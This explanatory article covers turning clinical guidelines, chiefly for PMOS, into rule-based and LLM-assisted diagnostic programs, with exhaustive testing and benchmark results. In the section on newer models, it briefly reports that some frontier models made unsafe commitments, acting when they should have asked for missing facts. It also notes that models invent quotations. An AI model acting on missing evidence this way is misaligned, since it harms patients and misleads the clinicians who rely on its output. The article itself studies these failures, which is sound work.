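A proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down, and an encoder who misread the guideline may write the same misreading into the property. The same applies to newer systems such as VerClin, which uses formal constraints to align a language model's clinical reasoning with guidelines. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) reports that this improved guideline adherence on public benchmarks, but the constraints are themselves an encoding and need checking too.

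### Running test cases

A test case pairs a patient's data with the verdict the program should return. An older draft of HL7's guide to computable guidelines describes having at least one positive and one negative case as typical. The current draft adds that a test finding can reopen an earlier decision, so a failed test may lead the team to reconsider how it interpreted the guideline.

The expected verdict should come from someone who has not seen the program's answer. Marcos, Berger and colleagues (2001) compared the encoded jaundice guideline with what a paediatrician did in test cases. If the two differ, the program, the doctor or the guideline may be wrong, so someone has to investigate each difference.

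Cases are most useful at the boundary of a criterion. Testing a patient whose cycles last exactly 35 days shows whether the program uses "more than 35" or "at least 35", whereas a patient with 60-day cycles meets both criteria. In *CodeClinic* (2026), a language model writes Python functions from guidelines and verifies them with a small set of questions that have known answers. Cases used to correct a program can't then test it independently, so the team should keep some back.

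### Testing every combination for PMOS

The core of the PMOS program is small enough to test on every possible case. The patient is an adult or an adolescent, each of the three features is present or absent, and each of the three blood tests (TSH, prolactin and 17-hydroxyprogesterone) is normal, abnormal or not done. This gives 2 × 2³ × 3³ = 432 cases. For simplicity, an abnormal result here means that the patient has the condition that test checks for.

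In the decision table for the inclusion criteria, four of the eight feature combinations qualify in adults and two of the eight in adolescents, for a total of 6 out of 16.

For each qualifying combination, the 27 sets of blood results divide as follows:

- In 1 set, all three tests are normal, so the program confirms the diagnosis.
- In 7 sets, no test is abnormal but at least one is missing. (Each test is either normal or not done, which gives 2³ = 8 sets, minus the one in which all are normal.)
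- In the other 19 sets, at least one test is abnormal.

Multiplying by the 6 qualifying combinations gives 6 confirmed cases, 42 waiting for tests and 114 with another condition. The 10 combinations that don't qualify account for the other 270 cases. Of these, 108 are adolescents "at risk", because 4 adolescent combinations have that label and each has 27 sets of blood results.

These totals assume that the program applies the inclusion criteria first, as the guideline's flow chart does. The workflow with status values looks for other conditions first, which changes two of the totals.

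| Verdict | Inclusion criteria first | Other conditions first |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for tests | 42 | 42 |
| Another condition found | 114 | 304 |
| Criteria not met | 270 (108 at risk) | 80 (32 at risk) |

The 190 cases whose verdict changes with the order are patients who don't meet the PMOS criteria but have an abnormal blood test. The second order is safer for them because its verdict draws attention to the abnormal result. Both orders give a PMOS diagnosis to the same patients.

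If the encoding treats "not done" as "normal", it confirms the diagnosis for every qualifying patient without an abnormal result, which is 6 × 8 = 48 cases. At least one test is missing in 42 of these cases, including 6 in which the patient has had no blood tests.

One positive and one negative test case could easily miss this error. The program correctly confirms the diagnosis in a woman with all three features and normal blood results, and correctly identifies another condition in a woman with a raised TSH. Testing all 432 cases finds the error, but ten chosen at random would miss it more than a third of the time.

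The full test also catches an encoding that applies the adult rule to adolescents. That program wrongly confirms two cases and lists another 14 for tests, although these patients should be classed as "at risk".

Clinicians can review 16 rows of feature combinations and a short rule for the blood tests, and software can combine them into an answer key, so nobody has to work out all 432 answers by hand. The clinicians should write the rows and the rule from the guideline without looking at the program. The rows and the rule are then a second encoding of the guideline, but they are short enough for a clinician to read in full.

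The test doesn't check thresholds, units or dates, because its inputs are already labels such as "present" or "normal". Thresholds, units and dates need their own boundary cases. If each feature can also be "not tested", the number of cases rises to 2 × 27 × 27 = 1,458, and adding FSH as a fourth blood test makes it 4,374. A computer can still run them all quickly.

### Circular testing

Testing becomes circular when the expected answers come from the encoding. Suppose an encoding wrongly sets the upper limit for a regular adult cycle at 45 days. A team asks a language model to write vignettes from the encoded rules, and one describes a 30-year-old woman with 40-day cycles, with "regular" as the expected answer. The program returns "regular" and passes, although the guideline counts her cycles as irregular.

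Such vignettes can still show whether the software runs, whether it reaches every branch and whether a language model extracts the right facts from a written case. They cannot reveal a mistranslation of the guideline, because they test only how the program carries out its rules.

Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. It answered 55.4% correctly without feedback and 98.5% when it received a counterexample from the solver for each wrong answer. The solver checked answers against the encoded requirements, so both figures measure agreement with the encoding. If the encoding had the wrong pressure limit, the solver would have marked answers with that limit as correct.

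The researchers also planted 256 errors by altering requirements, and the solver detected 249 by comparing each altered version with the original encoding. This shows that the method is good at detecting changes, but it can't show that the original encoding was right.

The NICE researchers avoided this problem by comparing the program's recommendations with a clinician-validated interpretation of the guideline. A subtler version arises when one language model writes both the code and the test answers from the guideline. The answers don't come from the code, but both may contain the same misreading.

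### Errors in the guideline itself

All these checks compare the encoding with the guideline, with another encoding or with itself, so an encoding that passes them all can still be wrong if the guideline is wrong. For example, a program that used the old hirsutism threshold of 8, which apparently came from a misreading, would have faithfully encoded the advice at the time.

A conflict with another source doesn't prove that a guideline is wrong. When the jaundice guideline failed the quality standard, this showed that the two disagreed in some cases, but not which was better for the baby.

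The checks can still help a panel improve its wording. *Development of computable guidelines* recommends that specialists in health data draft and test the computable version while the panel is writing the text, so that each can improve the other. The next edition of the German intensive care indicators will address the uneven level of detail that von Dincklage and colleagues found. But studies of patients are needed to show whether a woman with a hirsutism score of 5 is better off with a diagnosis.

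## Reading the patient's record and running the workflow

The exhaustive test of the PMOS program starts from labels such as "present", "normal" and "not done". In a clinic, those labels must come from a patient's record, and even perfect rules can give a wrong verdict if a label is wrong. The NICE researchers traced most errors in their vignette test to wrong labels.

### Coded entries

Laboratory results usually arrive as coded entries, which the program finds through its value sets. LOINC, a widely used code system for laboratory tests, has separate codes for the same hormone depending on the type of sample, the kind of unit, and whether the sample was taken before or after a stimulation test. If the value set lacks a code that the local laboratory uses, the program records "not tested" and the patient has a needless second blood test.

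A value set with too many codes is more dangerous. For example, it might mix 17-hydroxyprogesterone results from before and after the stimulation injection. A result of 12 nmol/L in an ordinary sample calls for the stimulation test, but a program that treated the sample as taken after the injection would compare the result with the 30 nmol/L threshold and mark the disorder as excluded.

A coded entry does not always contain a result. FHIR gives each laboratory entry a status, which may be "cancelled" or "entered in error". A rule that checks only whether a prolactin entry exists would count a cancelled test as completed. FHIR can also mark a diagnosis as confirmed, provisional or refuted. A rule that searches for the thyroid disease code without checking this field could count the disease as present even though a doctor has ruled it out.

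Laboratories report values outside a machine's range with a symbol, such as "<0.3". A program that accepts only plain numbers may discard this result and record "not tested". FSH was undetectable in the dance instructor whose periods had stopped, so such a program would have lost the result that pointed to her diagnosis.

Each result also has several dates. The rules on cycle phase and time of day depend on when the sample was taken, not when the laboratory released the result. Doctors copy old results into new notes, so a normal TSH in yesterday's note may be years old. The guideline's context statement sets no maximum age for the blood tests, so the clinic's doctors have to choose one.

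Treatment can hide the finding that a rule depends on. *GuideTree* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Chinese eligibility criteria for high blood pressure, which normally require readings of at least 140/90 on three non-consecutive days. Reviewers may accept lower readings if the patient has a documented history and takes blood pressure drugs. In PMOS, the contraceptive pill can produce a regular monthly bleed whatever the patient's own cycle would be, so "bleeds every 28 days" is not evidence of regular cycles in a woman who takes it.

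### Free-text notes

Cycle length, hair growth, weight loss and exercise habits often appear only in a doctor's notes, and finding a symptom there with a word search doesn't mean the patient has it. *ClinicalBench* (2026), which uses hospital records, found that 15.7% of the mentions it analysed did not describe something the patient currently had. Most of these (11.2% of all mentions) were explicit denials, and the rest were possible, historical, conditional or hypothetical.

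Its software sorts the mentions by trigger phrases. "Denies" and "no evidence of" mark a finding as absent, "likely" marks it as uncertain, and "screening for" marks it as hypothetical. In a sample of 189 mentions, the software recognised absence with 98% precision and 96% recall. Only half of its "possible" labels were right, and the errors often came from a hedging word near a definite finding. Labelling a definite disease as possible does little harm in an exclusion step, because either label blocks the PMOS diagnosis.

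Researchers interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) had clear ideas about which notes to trust. They wanted the model to have the less reliable notes as background but not use them as a primary source. For PMOS, the program could rank a laboratory entry above a sentence about the result, and an ultrasound report above a later summary of it.

Some of the researchers also suggested that the model rate its own confidence, but such ratings tend to be unreliable. Making the model quote the passage behind each fact is more useful, because ordinary software can then check that the passage exists. This catches invented quotations, but not passages the model misread.

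Repeated checking also helps. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 recorded one protein's staining pattern from pathology reports with 87% accuracy at first and 93% after repeatedly checking its own work.

Omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. They found added text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% for deleted text. Asking a second model whether the first one missed anything is therefore a weak safeguard.

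A fixed list of questions works better, because a missing answer shows up as a blank. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* similarly gives the model the rules along with the vignette and tells it to produce only facts that the rules use. But any finding outside the rules is left out. For example, wide purple stretch marks suggest Cushing's syndrome, but a PMOS program with no question about them would not record them. The clinician's entry for "other causes" has to cover such findings.

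### Denied or not mentioned

A note can record that the patient has a symptom, record that she doesn't, or not mention it. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) tested how consistently models separate these three cases. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano read hospital discharge summaries and filled in 17 items, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury. The possible answers were "yes", "no" (explicitly negated in the note) and "not documented". Three prompts gave the same instructions in different words.

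On 6,500 summaries, the smaller model's answers differed between prompts 24,523 times.

| Conflicting answers | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

On a sample of 1,500 summaries, the larger model was no more consistent overall, with a median kappa between prompts of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the small model. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", kappa rose to 0.91 for the large model and 0.81 for the small one. The larger model was therefore more consistent in judging whether a finding was present, but not in distinguishing a recorded "no" from a finding the summary didn't mention.

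An exclusion step can't treat "no" and "not mentioned" as the same answer. It can lower the risk of confusing them by accepting "no" only with a quoted denial and changing every other "no" to "not mentioned". Murin measured agreement between prompts without a human answer key, so the study doesn't show how often the shared answers were right. The models also ran without a reasoning mode, and using one might have helped.

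Whether a missing entry means "no" also depends on the document. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) gives models the same short list of paper titles under two descriptions. If the list is the master index of a conference, a missing title means that the conference didn't publish the paper. If it is a digest of highlights, the conference may or may not have published it. A clinic's own prescription list is like the digest, because a patient may get the pill elsewhere, so the program should ask whether she takes it before relying on a hormone test.

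### One record, entry by entry

The table shows how a program should handle entries in an invented record. The patient is 28.

| Entry | What the program records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Periods every 6 to 7 weeks" | Irregular cycles present | 42 to 49 days is over the limit of 35 |
| Doctor's hirsutism score of 9 | Androgen excess present | Every reading of the threshold counts 6 or more |
| TSH in the laboratory's range, two months old | Thyroid dysfunction excluded | Suitable, recent result |
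| "Denies milky discharge from the breasts", no prolactin result | Excess prolactin not tested | A denied symptom can't replace the blood test |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone 4.1 nmol/L at 3.40 p.m. | Adrenal disorder inconclusive | The level falls during the day |
| "Ovarian insufficiency ruled out at previous clinic" | Ovarian insufficiency not tested | No FSH result to judge |
| "Mother has hypothyroidism" | No change | Family history |
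| "Screening for Cushing's syndrome planned" | Cushing's syndrome added, not tested | The doctor suspects it |

The verdict is "waiting for tests". The program requests prolactin and FSH, asks the previous clinic for its results, and suggests repeating 17-hydroxyprogesterone early in the morning, before ovulation. It also waits for the Cushing's result and asks whether the patient takes the pill.

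A poorly designed program would confirm PMOS from the same record, even though only one of the four routine tests has a usable result. It would treat the denied symptom as a normal prolactin result, accept "ruled out" without a test result, ignore the time of the afternoon sample and overlook that the screening is still planned.

### A model answers each question in a tree

One way to run a guideline is to have a language model answer one question at a time. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) turned guidelines on headache, low back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees. At each point in a tree, ordinary software asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a yes-or-no question and followed the branch that matched the answer. If a step required two of three features, the model judged each feature and the software counted them.

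The researchers tested the system five times on 323 vignettes, which another language model had written from the trees. It found every case that needed referral, but so would a program that referred everyone. All 99 back pain vignettes and 91 of the 96 prostate vignettes called for referral.

The headache set is more informative, with 98 vignettes that needed referral and 30 that didn't. The system's precision was 0.82, so it wrongly referred 21 or 22 of the 30. Its F1 score was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for a program that always referred.

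The system scored an F1 of only 0.06 on those 30 vignettes when it had to choose the exact pathway, which is a harder task. This score probably overstates the failure, because it is averaged over pathways and each wrongly chosen pathway can add a zero to the average. Even so, the system referred about 70% of the patients it should not have referred.

Deng and colleagues attribute much of this to negation. The system tended to refer patients even when the vignette contained phrases such as "denies neurological deficits". It also stopped earlier than the guideline's path does. The trees put urgent signs first, so one wrong "yes" near the start ends the process. The model has many chances to make that mistake in a long tree. If it wrongly answers "yes" to 6% of questions, a tree with 20 questions will lead it to refer about 71% of healthy patients (1 − 0.94²⁰).

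The system did better on questions about numbers. It correctly handled all five prostate vignettes that didn't need referral, because a laboratory value is either above the threshold or not. It had more trouble with questions about time, and in the back pain guideline it sometimes confused a first episode within the past 12 weeks with pain that had not improved after one to six weeks.

When a workflow decides whether to refer a patient, an unnecessary referral is safer than a missed one. The same design could cause a more dangerous error in a PMOS exclusion step. The model might answer "no" to "Does the patient have excess prolactin?" when she was never tested, which would rule out that cause without evidence. To prevent this, the question would need to allow the workflow's four status values as answers.

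Deng and colleagues did not use real clinical notes, which are often incomplete and contain irrelevant detail.

### A model reads and a rule engine decides

Another arrangement uses the model only for language. Lu and colleagues built it into a system called MedDEx, which works in three stages:

1. The model reads the record and fills in a fixed set of values, such as tumour size.
2. A rule engine computes whatever follows from those values, such as the cancer's stage, and selects the branch of the guideline.
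3. The model writes a recommendation, using only the guideline text for that branch.

Lu and colleagues measured 96.3% agreement with Qwen3-8B on a benchmark called MEGA-CDP. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, built it by having GPT-5.2 turn guidelines into trees and write a patient case for each route through a tree. Lu and colleagues compiled their rules from the same trees, so the 96.3% measures how well the model read the cases, not how well the guidelines were translated.

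On the multiple-choice benchmark MedGUIDE, MedDEx scored 69.7%, only slightly above the model alone at 68.8%, because the rules often leave the model more than one option to choose from. MedAgents, a system in which several model "specialists" discuss the patient, scored 69.4% and used 20.7 model calls and 152.3 seconds per case, compared with 2.0 calls and 1.1 seconds for MedDEx.

A separate experiment compared rules with a prompted model. Both received the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage, and had to choose one of nine treatment situations. The rules matched the situation in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 38.3% of cases when the prompt listed the situations, and in 59.5% when the prompt also contained the guideline's entry rules. More elaborate prompts, including worked examples and a vote among five answers, did no better. With step-by-step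 reasoning, the model chose the right broad group as often as the rules did (94.2%), but it chose the exact situation less often.

How well the rules worked depended on the quality of their inputs. When Lu and colleagues kept the rules the same but replaced the structured facts with a free-text profile and a stage predicted by the model, exact agreement dropped from 67.0% to 24.7%.

Reading real records remained the weak point. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases from more than ten hospitals in China for *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*. A lung cancer's stage combines categories for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M), and a prediction counted as correct only if all three were right. MedDEx got 18% to 32% of stages right, depending on the model and the language of the record.

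Much of this comes from errors compounding across the separate scores. One small model, reading English records, got T right in 52% of cases, N in 71% and M in 67%. If the errors were independent, all three would be right in 25% of cases. Lu and colleagues measured 27%. Errors compound in the same way in an exclusion step. If a program reads each of four blood tests correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads all four correctly for 89% of patients.

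The system's handling of missing facts would be unsafe in a step that rules out other causes. When it assigns M, the metastasis category, it counts only confirmed spread and filters out uncertain descriptions, so "possible metastasis" becomes "no metastasis". For patients whose cancer has spread, the rules first check for a treatable mutation and send everyone without a recorded one, including patients whose mutation test is missing, to the routes for patients with no mutation. The last model call can include the fact that the result is unknown, but the rules have already chosen the branch. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate a version with stricter checks or the option to give no answer.

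### A fixed tree with model checks

Before reading any patient's record, Ge and colleagues' GuideTree turns a guideline into a complete, fixed procedure of yes-or-no checks joined by "and" and "or". Each check specifies the documents it may use and any codes, thresholds and time limits. For nerve damage from diabetes, one check looks for the diagnosis in discharge documents and another for abnormal nerve tests in examination reports.

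A model first summarizes each document in about 50 characters, and the software uses these summaries only to decide which documents to open. For each check, the model then reads the full text of those documents and returns true or false, with supporting passages and a reason. Ordinary software combines the answers.

The system also chooses the structure of the tree in advance. Based on cases with known answers, it splits a complex check into smaller ones when the gain in certainty justifies the extra resources and complexity. It then fixes the order, starting with checks that use few resources and often decide the result.

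The researchers tested GuideTree on 1,000 cases from insurance and medical record review, with up to 106 documents per case. With four models, its F1 scores ranged from 84.5% to 92.8%. These were 3.3 to 7.6 points above the best automatic alternative and at most 0.6 points below a tree written by experts.

The fixed order made the results more repeatable. On chronic disease cases, GuideTree and the experts' tree each gave the same decision in 99% of reruns. The other methods ranged from 72% to 90%, and GuideTree dropped to 88% when Ge and colleagues removed the fixed order. Order matters because a system that stops early reads different evidence if it starts in a different place. GuideTree took 22 seconds per case, compared with 128 seconds for putting the whole record into one prompt.

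Repeatable decisions can still be wrong. GuideTree's F1 on those cases was 92.0%, so most of its errors probably recur on every run. Recurring errors are easier to find and correct in an audit, but a second run won't reveal them.

Two features would need to change for PMOS. The checks return only true or false, so a missing thyroid test would look the same as a normal one. The program can also stop early, but it should always finish the routine blood tests.

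### What a reviewer can check

All three designs leave a record of how they reached a decision, but they expose different parts of it.

| Design | What a reviewer can check | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers each question | Every question, answer and branch | Why the model answered as it did |
| Model reads, rule engine decides | The extracted facts, the calculations and the chosen branch | Whether the facts match the record, unless the system stores the passages |
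| Fixed tree with model checks | Each answer with its supporting passages, in the same order every time | Evidence in documents that the software never opened |

When MedDEx makes a mistake, a reviewer can tell whether the model misread the record, the rules computed the wrong stage or branch, or the final text departed from the guideline. Rules also gave better explanations in a comparison by Lu and colleagues, who kept the computed stages the same. A judging model scored the reasons taken from the rules at 70.8 out of 100 and the model's own account at 46.5.

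For PMOS, it makes sense to combine a rule engine with a language model. Coded laboratory results can go straight to the rule engine. The language model is needed only to read the notes for cycle length, hair growth and medication, and it can quote a passage for each answer. The rule engine then sets the status values and the verdict. A clinician can check the model's few answers against the quoted passages.

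### Whether the results hold for newer models

Many of the models in these tests are old or small. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the models that read records for MedDEx had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MedDEx used the much stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to help write its rules.

Larger models read records much better than small ones. When Lu and colleagues simply prompted their small models, they got at most 3.4% of lung cancer stages exactly right. On a subset of the same benchmark, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 got 31% to 39% right and Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 36% to 61%. Qwen3.5-397B improved to between 42% and 75% when separate model calls judged T, N and M and a rule combined them.

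Larger models did not always follow guidelines better. When Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the guideline text with each case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right outcome in 75% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 63%, and the small Qwen3-8B in 61%. Lu and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B at 83% on the same cases with a different scoring method, so these percentages are comparable only within one study.

GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's steps most closely, but several models scored higher on outcomes, so a model can reach the correct answer even if it skips a step. All the models did worse when they had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, as they would in a clinic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still the most accurate, but its accuracy fell to 45%.

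Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, the newest from April 2026, on 1,586 decisions from US cancer guidelines. The models got between 16% and 37% fully right, and all nine missed the same 35.7%. Strict scoring accounts for some of these misses, because partly correct answers got no credit. Two oncologists who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the scores (kappa 0.94 and 0.79).

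In 348 of the items, the right response was to ask for a missing fact. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments, such as acting when they should have stopped to ask for information, three to five times as often as the other seven models, and they did not score higher overall. In 3% to 9% of items, a model's reasoning contained the correct next step but its final answer did not. A rule that blocks the diagnosis while a test is missing prevents both mistakes, however capable the model is.

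Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so a clinic should test its chosen model on its own notes. For an exclusion step, the most important thing to measure is how often the model answers "no" when the record doesn't mention the finding. A team can measure this by deleting a required result from records where clinicians have confirmed it, then checking whether the model reports it as missing.

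## Tests of AI systems on ruling out alternatives

Tests of medical AI usually measure whether the final diagnosis is right, which doesn't show whether the system ruled out other causes first. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Mapis* by running MAPIS, the AI system for diagnosing PMOS, on the same hospital patients with and without its exclusion step.

### How MAPIS works

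MAPIS follows the 2023 guideline, which still used the name PCOS. A language model first turns the patient's record into structured data, and five agents then share the work.

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Sends data to the other agents and decides which step comes next |
| Gynaecological endocrine agent | Assesses cycles, visible signs of androgen excess and blood androgens |
| Radiology agent | Reads the ultrasound description for follicle count and ovarian volume |
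| Exclusion agent | Checks laboratory results for other causes, including non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia, thyroid dysfunction and excess prolactin |
| Reporting agent | Applies the two-of-three rule and writes the report |

The agents' prompts draw on a knowledge graph, a network of connected medical concepts. A language model built the graph from the guideline and an expert consensus.

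The steps run in a fixed order:

1. The endocrine agent looks for irregular cycles and visible signs of androgen excess. A patient with both becomes a candidate for the diagnosis.
2. If she doesn't have both, the agent checks her blood androgens. Raised androgens with irregular cycles also make her a candidate.
3. If she still has only one feature, the radiology agent checks the ultrasound for polycystic ovaries, which can supply the second.
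4. The exclusion agent examines every candidate. If she passes, MAPIS returns "PCOS confirmed". Otherwise, it returns the name of the other cause.

A patient who never becomes a candidate gets the result "PCOS excluded".

Every patient must go through the fourth step before getting a positive diagnosis. But the exclusion agent is itself a language model, and the published algorithm lets it conclude only that the patient passes or that she has another cause. Both conclusions are wrong if the record contains no prolactin result. The algorithm also has no branch for cases where the endocrine agent answers "uncertain" about a feature.

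MAPIS also stops as soon as a patient can no longer reach two features, which saves computing time. For a woman with rapidly worsening hair growth and no other feature of PMOS, it would therefore stop before the exclusion agent checked for a tumour.

### Removing the exclusion step

He and colleagues tested MAPIS, running on GPT-4.1, on 170 patients seen at a hospital in Shenzhen, China, between August and October 2025. Some had PMOS, and the controls had abnormal bleeding because they weren't ovulating normally.

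| Measure | With the exclusion step | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.76% | 86.47% |
| Precision | 93.52% | 86.96% |
| Recall | 93.52% | 92.59% |

He and colleagues don't give the patient counts behind their percentages, but the counts can be worked out. They state that 100 patients had PMOS and 70 were controls. Recall would then have to be a whole-number percentage, so the reported 93.52% would be impossible. All six figures fit if 108 patients had PMOS and 62 were controls.

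```
With the exclusion step:
  recall    = 101 / 108          = 93.52%
  precision = 101 / (101 + 7)    = 93.52%
  accuracy  = (101 + 55) / 170   = 91.76%

Without it:
  recall    = 100 / 108          = 92.59%
  precision = 100 / (100 + 15)   = 86.96%
  accuracy  = (100 + 47) / 170   = 86.47%
```

The exclusion step therefore went with a fall in false positives from 15 to 7, or from 24% of the controls to 11%.

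MAPIS found 101 true cases with the exclusion step and 100 without it. The step comes last and can only remove diagnoses, so adding it should never increase the number of true cases found. Something else must have changed between the two runs. GPT-4.1 may have judged a patient's features differently the second time, which can happen even at the most repeatable setting. Or the reporting agent, also a language model, may have reached a different decision when it had no exclusion analysis to read. Whatever the cause, it may also account for some of the eight controls. He and colleagues report only one result for each version.

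The same arithmetic gives counts for other systems in the study.

| System | PMOS patients found (of 108) | Controls wrongly diagnosed (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPIS | 101 | 7 |
| MAPIS without the exclusion step | 100 | 15 |
| MAPIS with one agent doing the whole assessment | 101 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 alone, with passages from the guideline | 91 | 8 |
| MedAgents | 106 | 24 |

Two rows of the table required corrections. The published figures for the single-agent version fit 108 patients only if precision and recall were swapped, and the 98.51% recall printed for MedAgents seems to be a misprint of 98.15%. He et al. conclude that a single agent is too cautious and misses patients, but the corrected figures suggest that it missed no more patients than the full system and wrongly diagnosed 11 more controls.

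GPT-4.1 with guideline passages and no separate exclusion step had almost as few false positives as MAPIS. But it missed ten more patients with PMOS, so the main advantage of MAPIS over the same model was that it found more cases.

The precision of 93.52% also depends on the share of patients who had PMOS, which was 64%. In a clinic where 30% of patients had it, the same error rates would give a precision of about 78% with the exclusion step and 62% without it. The step would raise precision more there, but more than one in five PMOS diagnoses would still be wrong.

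### Where MAPIS departs from the guideline

The exclusion step in MAPIS can only be as good as the criteria that send patients to it, and some of those criteria differ from the guideline.

| Rule | Guideline | MAPIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hirsutism | A score of at least 4 to 6, depending on ethnicity | A score of at least 2 |
| Ovarian feature in adults | Ultrasound or AMH | Ultrasound only |
| Adolescents | Need both of the first two features, and the ovaries don't count | The same three steps as adults, with no "at risk" result |
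| Early ovarian failure | FSH test in the flow chart | Not among the named exclusions |

The hirsutism cut-off appears in the prompt for the endocrine agent. He and colleagues don't explain it, though it may come from the expert consensus in the knowledge graph. The cut-off makes a woman with irregular cycles and a score of 2 or 3 a candidate straight away, whereas under the guideline she would first have a blood androgen test.

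The lack of an adolescent branch is more serious. A 15-year-old with irregular cycles and polycystic ovaries would become a candidate, and if her blood tests were normal, the exclusion agent would not rule her out. The guideline would class her as "at risk" instead. The exclusion step doesn't correct this error in the inclusion criteria because it looks for other diseases, and she may have none.

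One false positive involved a different kind of error. MAPIS counted mild acne and hair growth as clinical androgen excess in a patient with a hirsutism score of 1 and normal testosterone and AMH. The model didn't apply its rule strictly enough, because the score was below even the prompt's cut-off of 2, and the prompt describes acne on its own as weak evidence. A rule engine would have rejected the score. He et al. instead call the error a "rigidity trap", in which the system follows explicit rules without an expert's discretion.

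In a second published case, MAPIS correctly handled an unusual patient with overly short cycles, raised blood androgens and normal-looking ovaries. General-purpose models tend to associate PMOS with long cycles, according to He and colleagues, but the endocrine agent retrieved the full definition and counted short cycles too.

### What the hospital cases left untested

He and colleagues included only patients with complete, structured records. This made the comparison between systems fair, but it left out missing data, the problem an exclusion step most needs to handle. Every patient had a prolactin result, so the study can't show whether the exclusion agent would have treated a missing one as normal.

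The controls also had only one type of disorder. The hospital didn't select any of them for having thyroid disease, excess prolactin or the adrenal disorder, the three conditions the exclusion agent is meant to detect, though some may have had one anyway. He and colleagues don't report which causes the agent named. If it rejected a control because it misread a normal TSH as abnormal, the case would still count as a success.

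A stronger test would include a group of patients for each alternative condition and records with a required result deleted. It would score the named cause as well as the final verdict.

He and colleagues also used a public data set from ten hospitals in Kerala, India. MAPIS classified 98 of its 109 test patients correctly, one more than the best conventional machine-learning model. The data set lacks free testosterone and DHEAS, so they didn't use it to evaluate the exclusion step.

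### Listing alternatives without a guideline

MAPIS gives its exclusion agent a set of diseases to look for. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could identify the alternative diagnoses themselves. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

The 29 vignettes came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each one presents a patient's case in stages, with questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Every model completed each vignette three times, and medical students scored the 16,254 responses against the manual's answers.

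The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. A model failed a question if it left out one correct answer or included one wrong one. If a question lists ten possible diseases and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole list right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A question with a single answer is much easier to get fully right.

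Rao and colleagues' other measures show a smaller gap. Overall accuracy, which seems to allow partial credit, was between 81% and 90% for all the models. After statistical adjustment for differences between questions, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. The models were therefore weaker at differential diagnosis, but they did not get four out of five diseases wrong.

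Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) carries comments from Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who works on digital health. She praises the design but raises several objections:

- The vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the scores too high.
- The models had no access to search, databases or other tools, which would make the scores too low.
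- Medical students scored the answers, which adds some subjectivity.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge the first two points. They also left optional reasoning settings off. Models that developers had optimised for reasoning still did better than the others, averaging 0.76 against 0.67 on a combined score. The study did not compare the models with doctors, and stronger models have appeared since.

For PMOS, the result supports using a fixed list. A program that already includes thyroid dysfunction, excess prolactin and the adrenal disorder doesn't need a model to suggest them. It would need a model only for suggestions under "other causes", where an incomplete list does less harm because a clinician reviews it.

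### Settling on one diagnosis too early

A model that is given the alternative diagnoses still has to recognise when the evidence doesn't yet rule them out. *MENTALBENCH* tests this with the exclusion rules of DSM-5. Language models wrote its 24,750 artificial cases from an encoding of these rules that a psychiatrist had checked, and each case comes with four possible diagnoses.

Two of the four case types matter most here. In ambiguous cases, the patient's symptoms fit two disorders and the fact that would separate them is missing, so the correct answer is both. In clear cases, that fact is present and rules out one disorder. In both types, the model is told to choose one or more answers, and only an exact match counts as correct.

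| Model | Ambiguous: both diagnoses remain | Clear: one is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55.4% | 2.5% |

The two columns have to be read together because a model that always chose two diagnoses could do well on the ambiguous cases without applying any exclusion rule, but would fail every clear one. Qwen 3 8B came close to doing this. CPGPrompt made a similar error when it referred most of the headache patients it should have ruled out. The commercial models instead usually chose one diagnosis, whether or not the evidence supported it.

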